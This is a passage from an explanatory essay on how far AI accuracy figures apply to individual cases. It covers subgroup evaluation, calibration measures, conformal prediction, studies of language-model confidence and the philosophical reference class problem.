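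The BoolQ average is a reasonable guide to most of its topics. Qwen3-14B scored 89.3% overall, and its scores across ten topic clusters ranged from 86.1% on laws and regulations to 93.6% on fiction. The same model's scores varied more on a college physics test, where it scored 69.6% overall but 57.1% on special relativity and 100% on solid-state physics.

HARMONY fell with size in the Qwen and Llama families but rose with size in Gemma and OLMo, so bigger models were not reliably more even. A steady average can also hide changes in evenness. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues followed two OLMo models through training, HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily while overall accuracy changed only slightly.

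### Whether one more summary number repeats the problem

HARMONY is a single number for a whole benchmark, so it loses information too. The type A and type B example shows how much.

| Share of A and B | Accuracy on A and B | Overall accuracy | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 96% and 60% | 92.4% | 0.17 |
| 90% and 10% | 92.4% and 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.47 |
| 50% and 50% | 96% and 60% | 78% | 1.00 |

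In the second row, the average is right for everyone, yet HARMONY is below 0.5 because the groups differ in size. In the third row, the average is wrong by 18 points for every user, but HARMONY is perfect because groups equally far from the average get equal shares.

The two-cluster example is extreme, but its cause also applies with more clusters. The bandwidth b grows with the spread of the accuracies, so multiplying every gap by ten leaves HARMONY almost unchanged unless the gaps are very small. In the paper's results, Qwen3-4B has a HARMONY of 0.757 in college biology, where its accuracy ranges from 72% to 89% across clusters, and a slightly higher 0.765 in college physics, where its accuracy ranges from 12% to 100%.

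Uzunoğlu and colleagues considered using the variance, which does reflect the size of the gaps, but preferred a measure with a fixed scale from 0 to 1. They describe HARMONY as a complement to the results for each topic. A low value can prompt a developer to look at those results. Someone with a question about special relativity needs the 57.1% itself, which can't be read from HARMONY.

### Small groups and crossed groups

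Accuracy figures for small groups are noisy. The 57.1% for special relativity means the model got 8 of 14 questions right. The smaller Qwen3-4B got two more of those questions right, and one more of the six on electromagnetism. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present these as cases where the weaker model is stronger, but differences this small could easily be luck.

The standard error of an accuracy figure is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n the number of cases. At 90% accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points either way with 1,000 cases, 6 with 100 and 8 with 50.

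*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how severe this problem can be in JF-ICR, a benchmark in which a model reads a Japanese company's answer to an investor. The model judges how firmly the company has committed itself, on a five-class scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. Of the 253 test cases, 139 are weak commitments and only 2 are strong refusals.

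One way to protect small groups is to rank models by their worst-class accuracy. But JF-ICR has only two strong refusals, so accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, with a standard error as high as 35 points. Chang and colleagues excluded worst-class accuracy from their rankings because they require at least 50 cases in the class that determines a score, and only two of the five classes are that large.

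Combining features makes the groups smaller and more numerous. NIST combines five regions, five age groups and two sexes into 50 groups. Adding ten yes-or-no features would make 51,200 groups, most of them empty in any realistic test set.

When a system is tested on many groups, its accuracy will look low for some of them by chance. Suppose a system is exactly 90% accurate for each of 50 groups, and the test includes 20 people from each. There is an 89% chance that the system will score 75% or less on at least one group. A journalist or regulator who looks only at the worst group would report a failure that doesn't exist.

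Advocates can reply that an uncertain figure is still better than none, as long as the margin of error is beside it. Evaluators can also recruit more people from rare groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, because a test set need not have the same mix as the population. Where neither is practical, statisticians can pull each small group's figure towards the overall one. If a system got 6 of 10 type B cases right, and the overall score counts as much as 20 further cases, the estimate is

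(10 × 60% + 20 × 92.4%) / 30 = 81.6%.

This reduces noise, but here it also makes accuracy for a weak group look much better than it is. Multicalibration, a stricter approach, requires accurate probabilities across many overlapping groups at once, but it too needs enough data on each group.

### Unequal scores from equally good predictions

Unequal scores do not always mean that a model treats one group worse. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually score differently across groups, because some groups contain more hard cases.

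Suppose a model predicts whether patients will develop a disease, and its risk estimate for each patient is exactly right. Some patients have a 2% risk. The model predicts "no disease" for them and is right 98% of the time. The rest have a 50% risk, so either prediction would be right only half the time. If 90% of younger patients are low-risk, the model's accuracy for younger patients is 93.2%. If only 50% of older patients are low-risk, its accuracy for them is 74%. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of low-risk patients, so neither more data nor better training would close it.

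Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled comparison. The evaluator reweights the whole population to have the same mix of some feature as the group, then compares the reweighted score with the group's score. In this example, reweighting all patients to match the older patients' mix of risks gives an accuracy of 74%, so the gap disappears. If the model were worse for older patients at the same level of risk, some of the gap would remain.

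They tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the groups' other characteristics explained much of the variation in performance when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance.

A bad model can also pass this comparison. If inputs predict outcomes in the same way for every group, any model that ignores group membership will pass when the evaluator controls for those inputs. A developer could have collected too few examples of the cases common among older patients, and the evaluator would attribute the resulting errors to case mix. The test labels can also be biased. If doctors missed a disease more often in one group, the labels contain those mistakes, and neither kind of evaluation can reveal them without outside knowledge.

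This objection matters most to someone deciding whether a model is unfair. For an older patient who knows only their age, 74% is the right estimate whatever the cause. If the patient also knows they are low-risk, the right estimate is 98%, and the 74% figure would mislead them just as the overall score does.

### Model cards and the EU AI Act

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, including Gebru and Raji, proposed publishing group results in a standard short document that accompanies a model and sets out its intended uses, test data, performance and limitations. A card should name the groups, instruments and conditions that could affect performance, then report results for each factor separately and for combinations of them. Their example card covers a program that detects smiles. When the program labelled a face "smiling", it was wrong much more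 often for older men than for other groups.

Many developers now publish model cards, but the format is voluntary, and developers can choose to report only overall benchmark scores. Publishing accuracy for each group also doesn't necessarily change what users do.

The EU AI Act makes some of these disclosures compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and obliges providers to state that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. They must describe performance for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, but only "when appropriate". The Act sets no minimum group size and does not require figures for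 crossed groups, so a provider could comply by reporting separate figures for women and for Black people without reporting one for Black women.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, the instructions will go to the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, and Article 13 does not require the hospital to pass the figures on to its patients. Neither article will usually cover a student asking a general-purpose chatbot a chemistry question, because that use is not high-risk.

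## The case for a reliability estimate with every prediction

A student who asks a chatbot a chemistry question can seldom look up an accuracy figure for a relevant group, and a patient may belong to a dozen groups with different figures. Some researchers therefore want the system to attach a reliability estimate to each answer. Nobody then has to list the groups in advance, and the estimate can draw on everything in the input, including features no one thought to label.

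*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Candès, 2023) treats conveying uncertainty as basic data ethics, since a user's decision may depend on it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two language models with the same overall accuracy of 90%. One model's confidence drops on the questions it gets wrong, so its users know which answers to check, but the other model's wrong answers look just like its right ones.

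Suppose the system in the type A and type B example gave a reliability estimate of 96% with every type A answer and 60% with every type B answer. A user who is right 75% of the time could then gain the full 15 correct answers per 1,000 by overriding only the answers marked 60%, without knowing that the two types exist.

### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers already compute a number that looks like such an estimate. The last layer of a neural network gives each possible answer a raw score, z, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

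pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

The network's answer is the class with the largest p, and that p is its confidence.

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(the answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A calibrated confidence is therefore still a frequency over a group, the cases that get the same score. When a calibrated system gives a patient's scan a confidence of 80%, it is right on 80% of the scans that get that score. Those scans may all be equally hard, or half may be easy ones that the system always gets right and half hard ones that it gets right only 60% of the time. The system is calibrated either way. The estimate is a conditional accuracy like those in a model card, except that the model rather than a person sorts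 the cases into groups.

To check calibration, researchers need test cases with known answers. They sort the cases into bins by confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence, which gives a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

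ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and give its estimate for each. They removed problems that already had solutions or were badly posed, and the model solved nine of the remaining 87.

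| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 points | 23.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 points | 12.4 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 points | 10.7 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 points | 4.1 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 points | 1.0 |

The last column adds up to 51.3 points before rounding, so the ECE is 0.513. The model picked these research problems itself, so we can't learn much from the result about its confidence on everyday questions.

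ECE has two well-known weaknesses. It depends on where the bins begin and end, and a bin may hold very few cases, like the single problem in the last row. It also does not measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has an ECE of zero if it presents its overall accuracy as the estimate for every answer.

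For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training language models to state their confidence, reports two other measures alongside ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). AUROC is the AUC of the confidence scores, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The type A and type B system shows how the three measures differ.

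| Confidence attached to type A and type B | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.4% and 92.4% | 0 | 0.070 | 0.50 |
| 96% and 60% | 0 | 0.059 | 0.73 |
| 99% and 90% | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.73 |

A lower Brier score is better. The first row is calibrated but doesn't help a user choose which answers to check. The third row ranks the answers as well as the second does, but its numbers are too high, especially for type B.

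### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the expected calibration error was 4.9% for an old five-layer network and 16.5% for a much more accurate 110-layer network. They could not prove the cause, but they suggest that training encourages overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

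The remedy they recommend, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax. Suppose the raw scores for three possible answers are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax turns them into 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence in that answer falls.

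Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled cases outside the training data. Guo and colleagues used a few thousand such cases for most of their image collections. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it cut another network's ECE from 5.5% to 1.9%. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls temperature scaling arguably the most common calibration method.

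The method has no formal guarantee. Among cases with similar confidence, it tends to bring confidence close to accuracy on average, if the cases come from the same source as those used to choose T. A single T also moves every answer's confidence in the same direction, so it can't correct a network that is overconfident on type B and underconfident on type A.

### Answering only some cases

A system can also abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, perhaps passing the case to a person. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory of this approach, called selective prediction, to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener on the trade-off between the error rate and the share of cases answered.

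Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases. It has a confidence of 99% on 500 of them, 90% on 300 and 70% on 200.

| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Share answered | Error rate among its answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 9.5% | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | 4.4% | 140 |
| 99% | 50% | 1.0% | 410 |

Raising the threshold from 70% to 90% prevents 60 errors but also withholds 140 correct answers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is and who handles the cases the system leaves unanswered.

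*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the threshold. A developer can set a maximum error rate and have the model answer as many cases as possible within it, or set the share of cases to be answered and minimize the error rate. The first way can come with a guarantee. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses a labelled sample to find a threshold that, with a probability the developer also chooses, keeps the true error rate among answered cases below the target.

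That guarantee covers the answered cases as a whole. In the middle row of the table, the error rate is 4.4% over all 800 answers, but 10% for answers given with 90% confidence and 1% for those given with 99%. If the system shows only its answers, users again have to rely on an average, though over a smaller and easier group of cases.

Selective prediction requires confidence scores that rank cases well, but the scores can be far off. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of success, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would do well to start with those 17 but ignore the forecast that at least three-quarters of them would be solved.

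### Distance from known cases

When a network misclassifies a case, its estimate of its own reliability may also be wrong. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) therefore computes a trust score from labelled examples instead. The method first discards the most isolated examples of each class, which may be outliers. For a new case, it measures the distance to the nearest remaining example of the predicted class, then to the nearest remaining example of any other class. The trust score is the second distance divided by the first.

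Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray "pneumonia". If the nearest pneumonia image is at a distance of 2 and the nearest image of another class is at a distance of 6, the trust score is 3. If the distances are reversed, the score is one third, which means the X-ray looks more like an image of another class.

The method works with any classifier and can reuse the classifier's training data. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, it identified correct answers better than the classifier's own confidence did when cases had a small or moderate number of features. Data with very many features, such as images, were harder, and the results depended on how the researchers measured distance. Distances between a network's internal representations of two images generally worked better than distances between the raw images.

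Jiang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a classifier with a high trust score probably agrees with the best possible classifier for the same inputs. Both can still be wrong if the case is of a kind so ambiguous that even the best classifier often errs. A trust score also isn't a probability. To turn a score of 3 into one, someone would have to count how often the classifier was right on past cases with scores near 3, which again gives a frequency over a group. A later method, *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022), combines a case's similarity to its neighbours with the classifier's own output.

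Out-of-distribution detectors test whether a case resembles the training data at all, whatever its class. They could flag the patient whose heart lies on the right side of the chest. Some detectors measure distance from the training cases. Others treat low model confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input, as in work by Hendrycks and Gimpel that Guo and colleagues cite.

A developer can set a detector's threshold using only familiar cases, for instance so that it wrongly flags 5% of them on average. That rate does not limit how many unfamiliar cases the detector will miss, because that depends on what they look like. A detector also measures how unusual a case looks, not how hard it is to judge, and an odd-looking scan can be easy to read while a type B case may look ordinary.

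### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the true one. The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. Barber explains it in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction*. With 999 calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of 10%, it works as follows.

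1. Train a model on one part of the data and set aside 999 other cases with known answers.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a candidate answer fits a case. A simple choice for a classifier is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
3. Compute the score of the true answer in each of the 999 cases, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Find the cut-off. With n cases and a tolerated error rate of α, it is the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.9 × 1,000, so the 900th smallest score is the cut-off.
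5. For a new case, output every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 900th score is 0.85, the set contains every answer the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns a patient probabilities of 70% for pneumonia, 20% for heart failure and 10% for a tumour, the set is pneumonia and heart failure. A clearer case would get one answer and a more doubtful one might get several, so the size of the set indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

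The proof assumes that the 999 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, as it is when all of them are independent draws from the same source. The score of the new case's true answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. Whenever it is, it falls at or below the cut-off, and the set contains the true answer.

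This argument doesn't require the model to be good or its probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model also reaches 90%, but with larger sets. Candès also gives an upper limit on the average rate, which is 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 90.1% here, if no two scores are equal.

This 90% is marginal coverage, an average over all new cases and over random draws of the calibration cases. For a particular draw of 999 calibration cases, the long-run rate will usually be between 88% and 92%. The rate can vary much more between kinds of case. In the type A and type B example, prediction sets that contain the truth for 95% of type A cases and 45% of type B cases satisfy the guarantee, because 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The "90%" label is also the same whether a patient's set has one answer or five.

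For numerical predictions, the basic method adds the same margin of error to every case, however hard it is. In a simulation that Candès describes, letting the margin vary with the case reduced the average interval length from 2.91 to 2.18 while coverage stayed at about 91%. Candès, Isaac Gibbs and John Cherian also developed a method that varies the cut-off to guarantee the chosen rate within each of several groups, such as age bands. The developer has to name the groups beforehand. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual input without either making assumptions about the data or producing uselessly large sets.

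### Confidence methods for language models

A language model can phrase one answer in many ways, so it is less clear what its confidence is. One option is to multiply the probabilities the model gave to each word or word fragment. But the result depends on the answer's length and wording as well as its content, and companies often don't share these probabilities with users.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is, with a figure such as "80% sure". This needs no extra data and works with any chatbot, but nothing guarantees that the figure is accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Kumaran that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer will be right.

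A third method runs the same question many times and measures how often the answers agree. If 17 of 20 runs give the same answer, agreement is 85%. This needs no labelled data either, though it costs 20 times as much computing and, for longer answers, requires a way to tell when two wordings mean the same thing. Agreement measures consistency, which is a different thing from accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, define the consistency of a model on a question with M options as

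1 − H / log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities that the model gives to the options. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four, and 1% on each of the others, has a consistency of 0.88 and a 1% chance of being right.

Developers can also train a separate predictor of success. Yax and colleagues did this for ten language models whose weights anyone can download, using roughly 10,000 to 100,000 multiple-choice questions with known answers. A small added component estimated each model's accuracy on a question from the model's internal state before it answered. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). The trained estimates had a correlation of 0.73, even though the test questions covered different topics from the training questions.

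Much of that success came from predicting consistency. On medical questions, one model's trained estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. The estimates never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, but the model did far worse than that on many questions because it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, where the test questions were more like the training questions, the estimates correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). A trained predictor therefore detects confident errors best on questions close to its training data, and any match between its estimates and real accuracy holds only on average across such questions.

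A reliability estimate can become better calibrated without getting better at detecting errors. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a small forecasting model's stated probabilities with those of a probe, a simple predictor that reads the model's internal state. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. The probe halved the expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.093 to 0.044, but the two had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76. A user would get more accurate percentages from the probe, but it would be no better at showing which forecasts to doubt.

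### How well calibrated language models are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 older models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but their answers were right 79% of the time. The size and direction of the gap depended on how hard the questions were. Models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, where they were right 59% of the time, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

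One of the sets, LifeEval, varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then state the chance that the guess was close enough. When "close enough" meant within one year, the average stated chance was 34% and the true chance was 10%. When it meant within 20 years, the figures were 81% and 92%. Five models trained to reason at length were much better calibrated on this task than the other six, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

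Calibration error is therefore an overall score too. If a test set mixes easy and hard questions in different proportions from those a user asks, its average calibration can mislead in the same way as its average accuracy. For example, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert questions, includes only questions that had stumped several leading models, so models are likely to be overconfident on it. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test lists calibration errors for nine of the ten highest entries, ranging from 20 to 57 points. Even so, calibration error can show that one model's confidence is much more trustworthy than another's when their accuracy is almost the same. The second and third entries are right on 46.5% and 46.4% of questions, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points.

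ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The paper also reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. That claim is weak, because its Brier score equals that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places, and because the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

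A model's confidence may track its accuracy but still reveal little about that model's particular weaknesses. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered "yes". Once Moran and Whiting adjusted for differences in overall accuracy, a model that was confident about a question was hardly more likely to solve it than one that was not. The models' self-assessments mostly reflected how hard a question is for language models in general.

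Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the problem to training. Models trained only to predict text are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training to make them helpful in conversation tends to harm calibration. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, they found scores on dozens of benchmarks in every report but no calibration figures in any of them.

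## The case that no accuracy figure belongs to a single case

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score describes only the group of cases that receive it. Each case also belongs to many other groups, and the system's accuracy may differ among them. Sceptics conclude that no accuracy figure belongs to the case itself. The philosophers among them ask which group to use, and the statisticians ask what data can prove about a single case.

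### The reference class problem

The English logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century in *The Logic of Chance*. He pointed out that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. One of his examples was the probability that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. Smith belongs both to the group of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the group of people with tuberculosis, and the two groups die at different rates. The twentieth-century philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this the reference class problem and advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

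Often no single class is the narrowest. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, borrow an example about a rodeo that 1,000 people attended, though only 10 paid. One attendee, Alfred, was a Canadian and a former Boy Scout.

| Class | Attended | Paid | Probability that Alfred paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 90% |
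| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 67% |

Neither of the two small classes contains the other, and Alfred is the only person in both. In this version, the exact counts happen to prove that he paid. If he had not, the nine Scouts and two Canadians who did pay would be 11 different people, but only 10 people paid. Percentages estimated from a sample of past cases rarely allow such a deduction.

An accuracy figure for an AI system has the same problem. Suppose a system is right on 160 of 200 test scans (80%) from patients over 70 and on 285 of 300 (95%) from a new type of scanner, and only 20 scans belong to both groups. These figures are of little use for an older patient on the new scanner, because the system could be right on as few as 5 of those 20 scans or on all of them. If the developer checks and finds 14 right answers, accuracy on them is 70%, lower than both other figures but with a margin of error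 of about 20 points either way. Narrowing the group by a third feature might leave only one scan or none.

Treating probability as a degree of belief does not avoid the problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every main interpretation of probability. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this argument to medicine. A doctor who regards a patient's chance of recovery as a degree of belief rather than a physical tendency still has to decide which objective facts should constrain that belief.

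### What an individual risk could mean

In 2013 the actress Angelina Jolie wrote that her doctors had estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) traces the figure to a genetic testing company's website, which gave a risk of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie's personal estimate was apparently the top of the range for that whole group.

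Dawid, a statistician, examines several ways of applying group figures to an individual and finds none of them fully satisfactory. In one of his examples, a student named Karl is about to sit a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of students fail statistics. Both figures describe groups that include this attempt, but neither reflects everything known about Karl's ability and the exam's difficulty. Similarly, a chatbot's chance of answering a chemistry question correctly could be taken to be its accuracy on other questions or the share of chatbots that get this one right.

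Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency stabilizes as the class becomes more detailed, and the class shrinks with every detail until it contains only one person. Once every detail of a case is fixed, including the right answer, a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input is either 0% or 100% accurate on it.

A group frequency is the right probability for a member of the group if you know nothing that distinguishes that member from the others. Conformal prediction assumes this exchangeability, and so does the argument for trusting the overall score. The members needn't be identical. Students differ in ability, but the overall failure rate is a fair estimate for Karl until you learn that he is unusually bright.

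Dawid also tries the opposite direction, starting with a forecast for each individual and testing the forecasts against groups. Suppose it rains only on even-numbered days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is right on average, but fails when tested on even-numbered days alone, when it rains 100% of the time. Dawid therefore requires forecasts to match the frequency in every subset that one could pick out in advance using the forecaster's information. Any two sets of forecasts that use the same information and pass this test must converge in the long run.

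This is a surprisingly strong result, but it doesn't give any single case its own probability. A forecaster could change any finite number of the forecasts and still pass, since the test applies only in the limit. Also, no general method is certain to produce forecasts that pass.

The correct figure also depends on the information available, as it did for the users who could tell type A from type B and those who couldn't. The whole test set is also a reference class, so the sceptical argument gives no reason to prefer the overall score. Dawid recommends using more detailed information when it is available, although very detailed forecasts are harder to check against outcomes. Dawid does not believe in objective individual risks, but would still trust a forecaster whose past forecasts had survived enough of these checks.

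### The dispute over violence-risk tools

Courts and parole boards use statistical tools to estimate how likely someone is to become violent. One program, COVR, might give a best estimate of 26% over the next several months, with a range of 20% to 32%. In 2007 Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke argued that the margin of error for an individual is far wider than for a group, and too wide for such tools to be useful.

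They illustrated this with a card game in which a player loses if the dealer turns up a diamond and wins otherwise. The player should win 75% of the time. Using Wilson's method, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, they calculated these 95% confidence intervals:

| Number of deals | Interval for the share won |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74–76% |
| 1,000 | 72–78% |
| 100 | 66–82% |
| 1 | 12–99% |

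Several researchers rejected the argument, including Karl Hanson and Philip Howard in 2010 and Douglas Mossman in 2014, while Hart and Cooke defended it in 2013. Dawid objects that the last row has no useful meaning. The share won in a single deal can only be 0% or 100%, so an interval such as 12–99% does not describe it. Wilson's method estimates an unknown proportion from an observed one, but nobody can observe a 75% success rate in one deal. The proportion is also already known, because the deck's make-up fixes the chance of winning at exactly 75%.

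The choice between revolvers in the article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl shows the problem with taking such intervals seriously. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving is 83%, and the same calculation gives an interval of 14–99%. With five bullets, the chance is 17% and the interval is 1–86%. The intervals mostly overlap, yet anyone forced to play should choose the revolver with one bullet.

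The critics are right about the interval, but their objection doesn't show that a tool's 26% is the right figure for a particular prisoner. The range of 20–32% can reflect uncertainty about a group's rate, and that uncertainty shrinks as researchers collect more data. No confidence interval measures whether that group is the right one for this prisoner, which is the reference class problem. Dawid notes that people on both sides of the dispute had largely avoided the question of what an individual risk means.

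### Why coverage at every point is impossible

The mathematical form of the argument concerns prediction sets, such as those from split conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that their average coverage is a weighted mean of the coverage in each group. Sets with only 45% coverage for type B could therefore still satisfy a 90% guarantee.

Even when overall coverage is high, it may be zero for a small enough group. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of patients are under 25, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and the doctor could still truthfully claim 95% coverage.

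A patient would prefer conditional coverage, which requires the set C(x) to contain the true outcome Y at the chosen rate for people with exactly their features, x:

P(Y is in C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the tolerated error rate. Vladimir Vovk, in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012), and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, in a 2014 paper, proved that this is impossible in any useful sense without assumptions about the data. If a method achieves it for every possible distribution, and the features are continuous, then its prediction intervals have infinite expected length at almost every point.

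The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* relies on a rare exception that the training data would almost never reveal. With α = 10%, it goes as follows.

1. Take the real distribution of patients, P. Choose any set of features x and any outcome y, however absurd, such as a fall in blood pressure of 1,000 mmHg.
2. Imagine another distribution, P′, which is the same except that a tiny share ε of patients have exactly the features x and the outcome y.
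3. Under P, continuous features have zero probability of matching x exactly. Under P′, therefore, a patient with features x is certain to have outcome y, and the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time.
4. The method has only n training cases to work from, and the chance that any of them is one of the exceptions is at most nε. With 1,000 cases and ε at one in a billion, that is one in a million. The method can't tell P from P′, so it must include y almost as often under P.
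5. Letting ε shrink to zero removes the "almost". Since y could be any number, every number has at least a 90% chance of being in the set, and the expected length is infinite.

This applies to every distribution with continuous features, including smooth and simple ones. A method cannot give short intervals on well-behaved data and infinite ones only on strange data, because it has no way to distinguish the two.

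When there are only finitely many possible answers, the sets are finite but just as useless. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that a method with 90% coverage at every point must include at least 90% of the possible answers on average. That means at least nine of ten possible diagnoses, or at least 1.8 of the two answers to a yes-or-no question. A method that ignored the patient, listing every answer 90% of the time and none otherwise, would achieve the same coverage with sets no larger on average.

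These theorems concern prediction sets, but similar limits apply to accuracy. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites impossibility results for estimating the conditional mean, which is the average outcome among cases with exactly the same features. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this mean is the system's accuracy on those cases.

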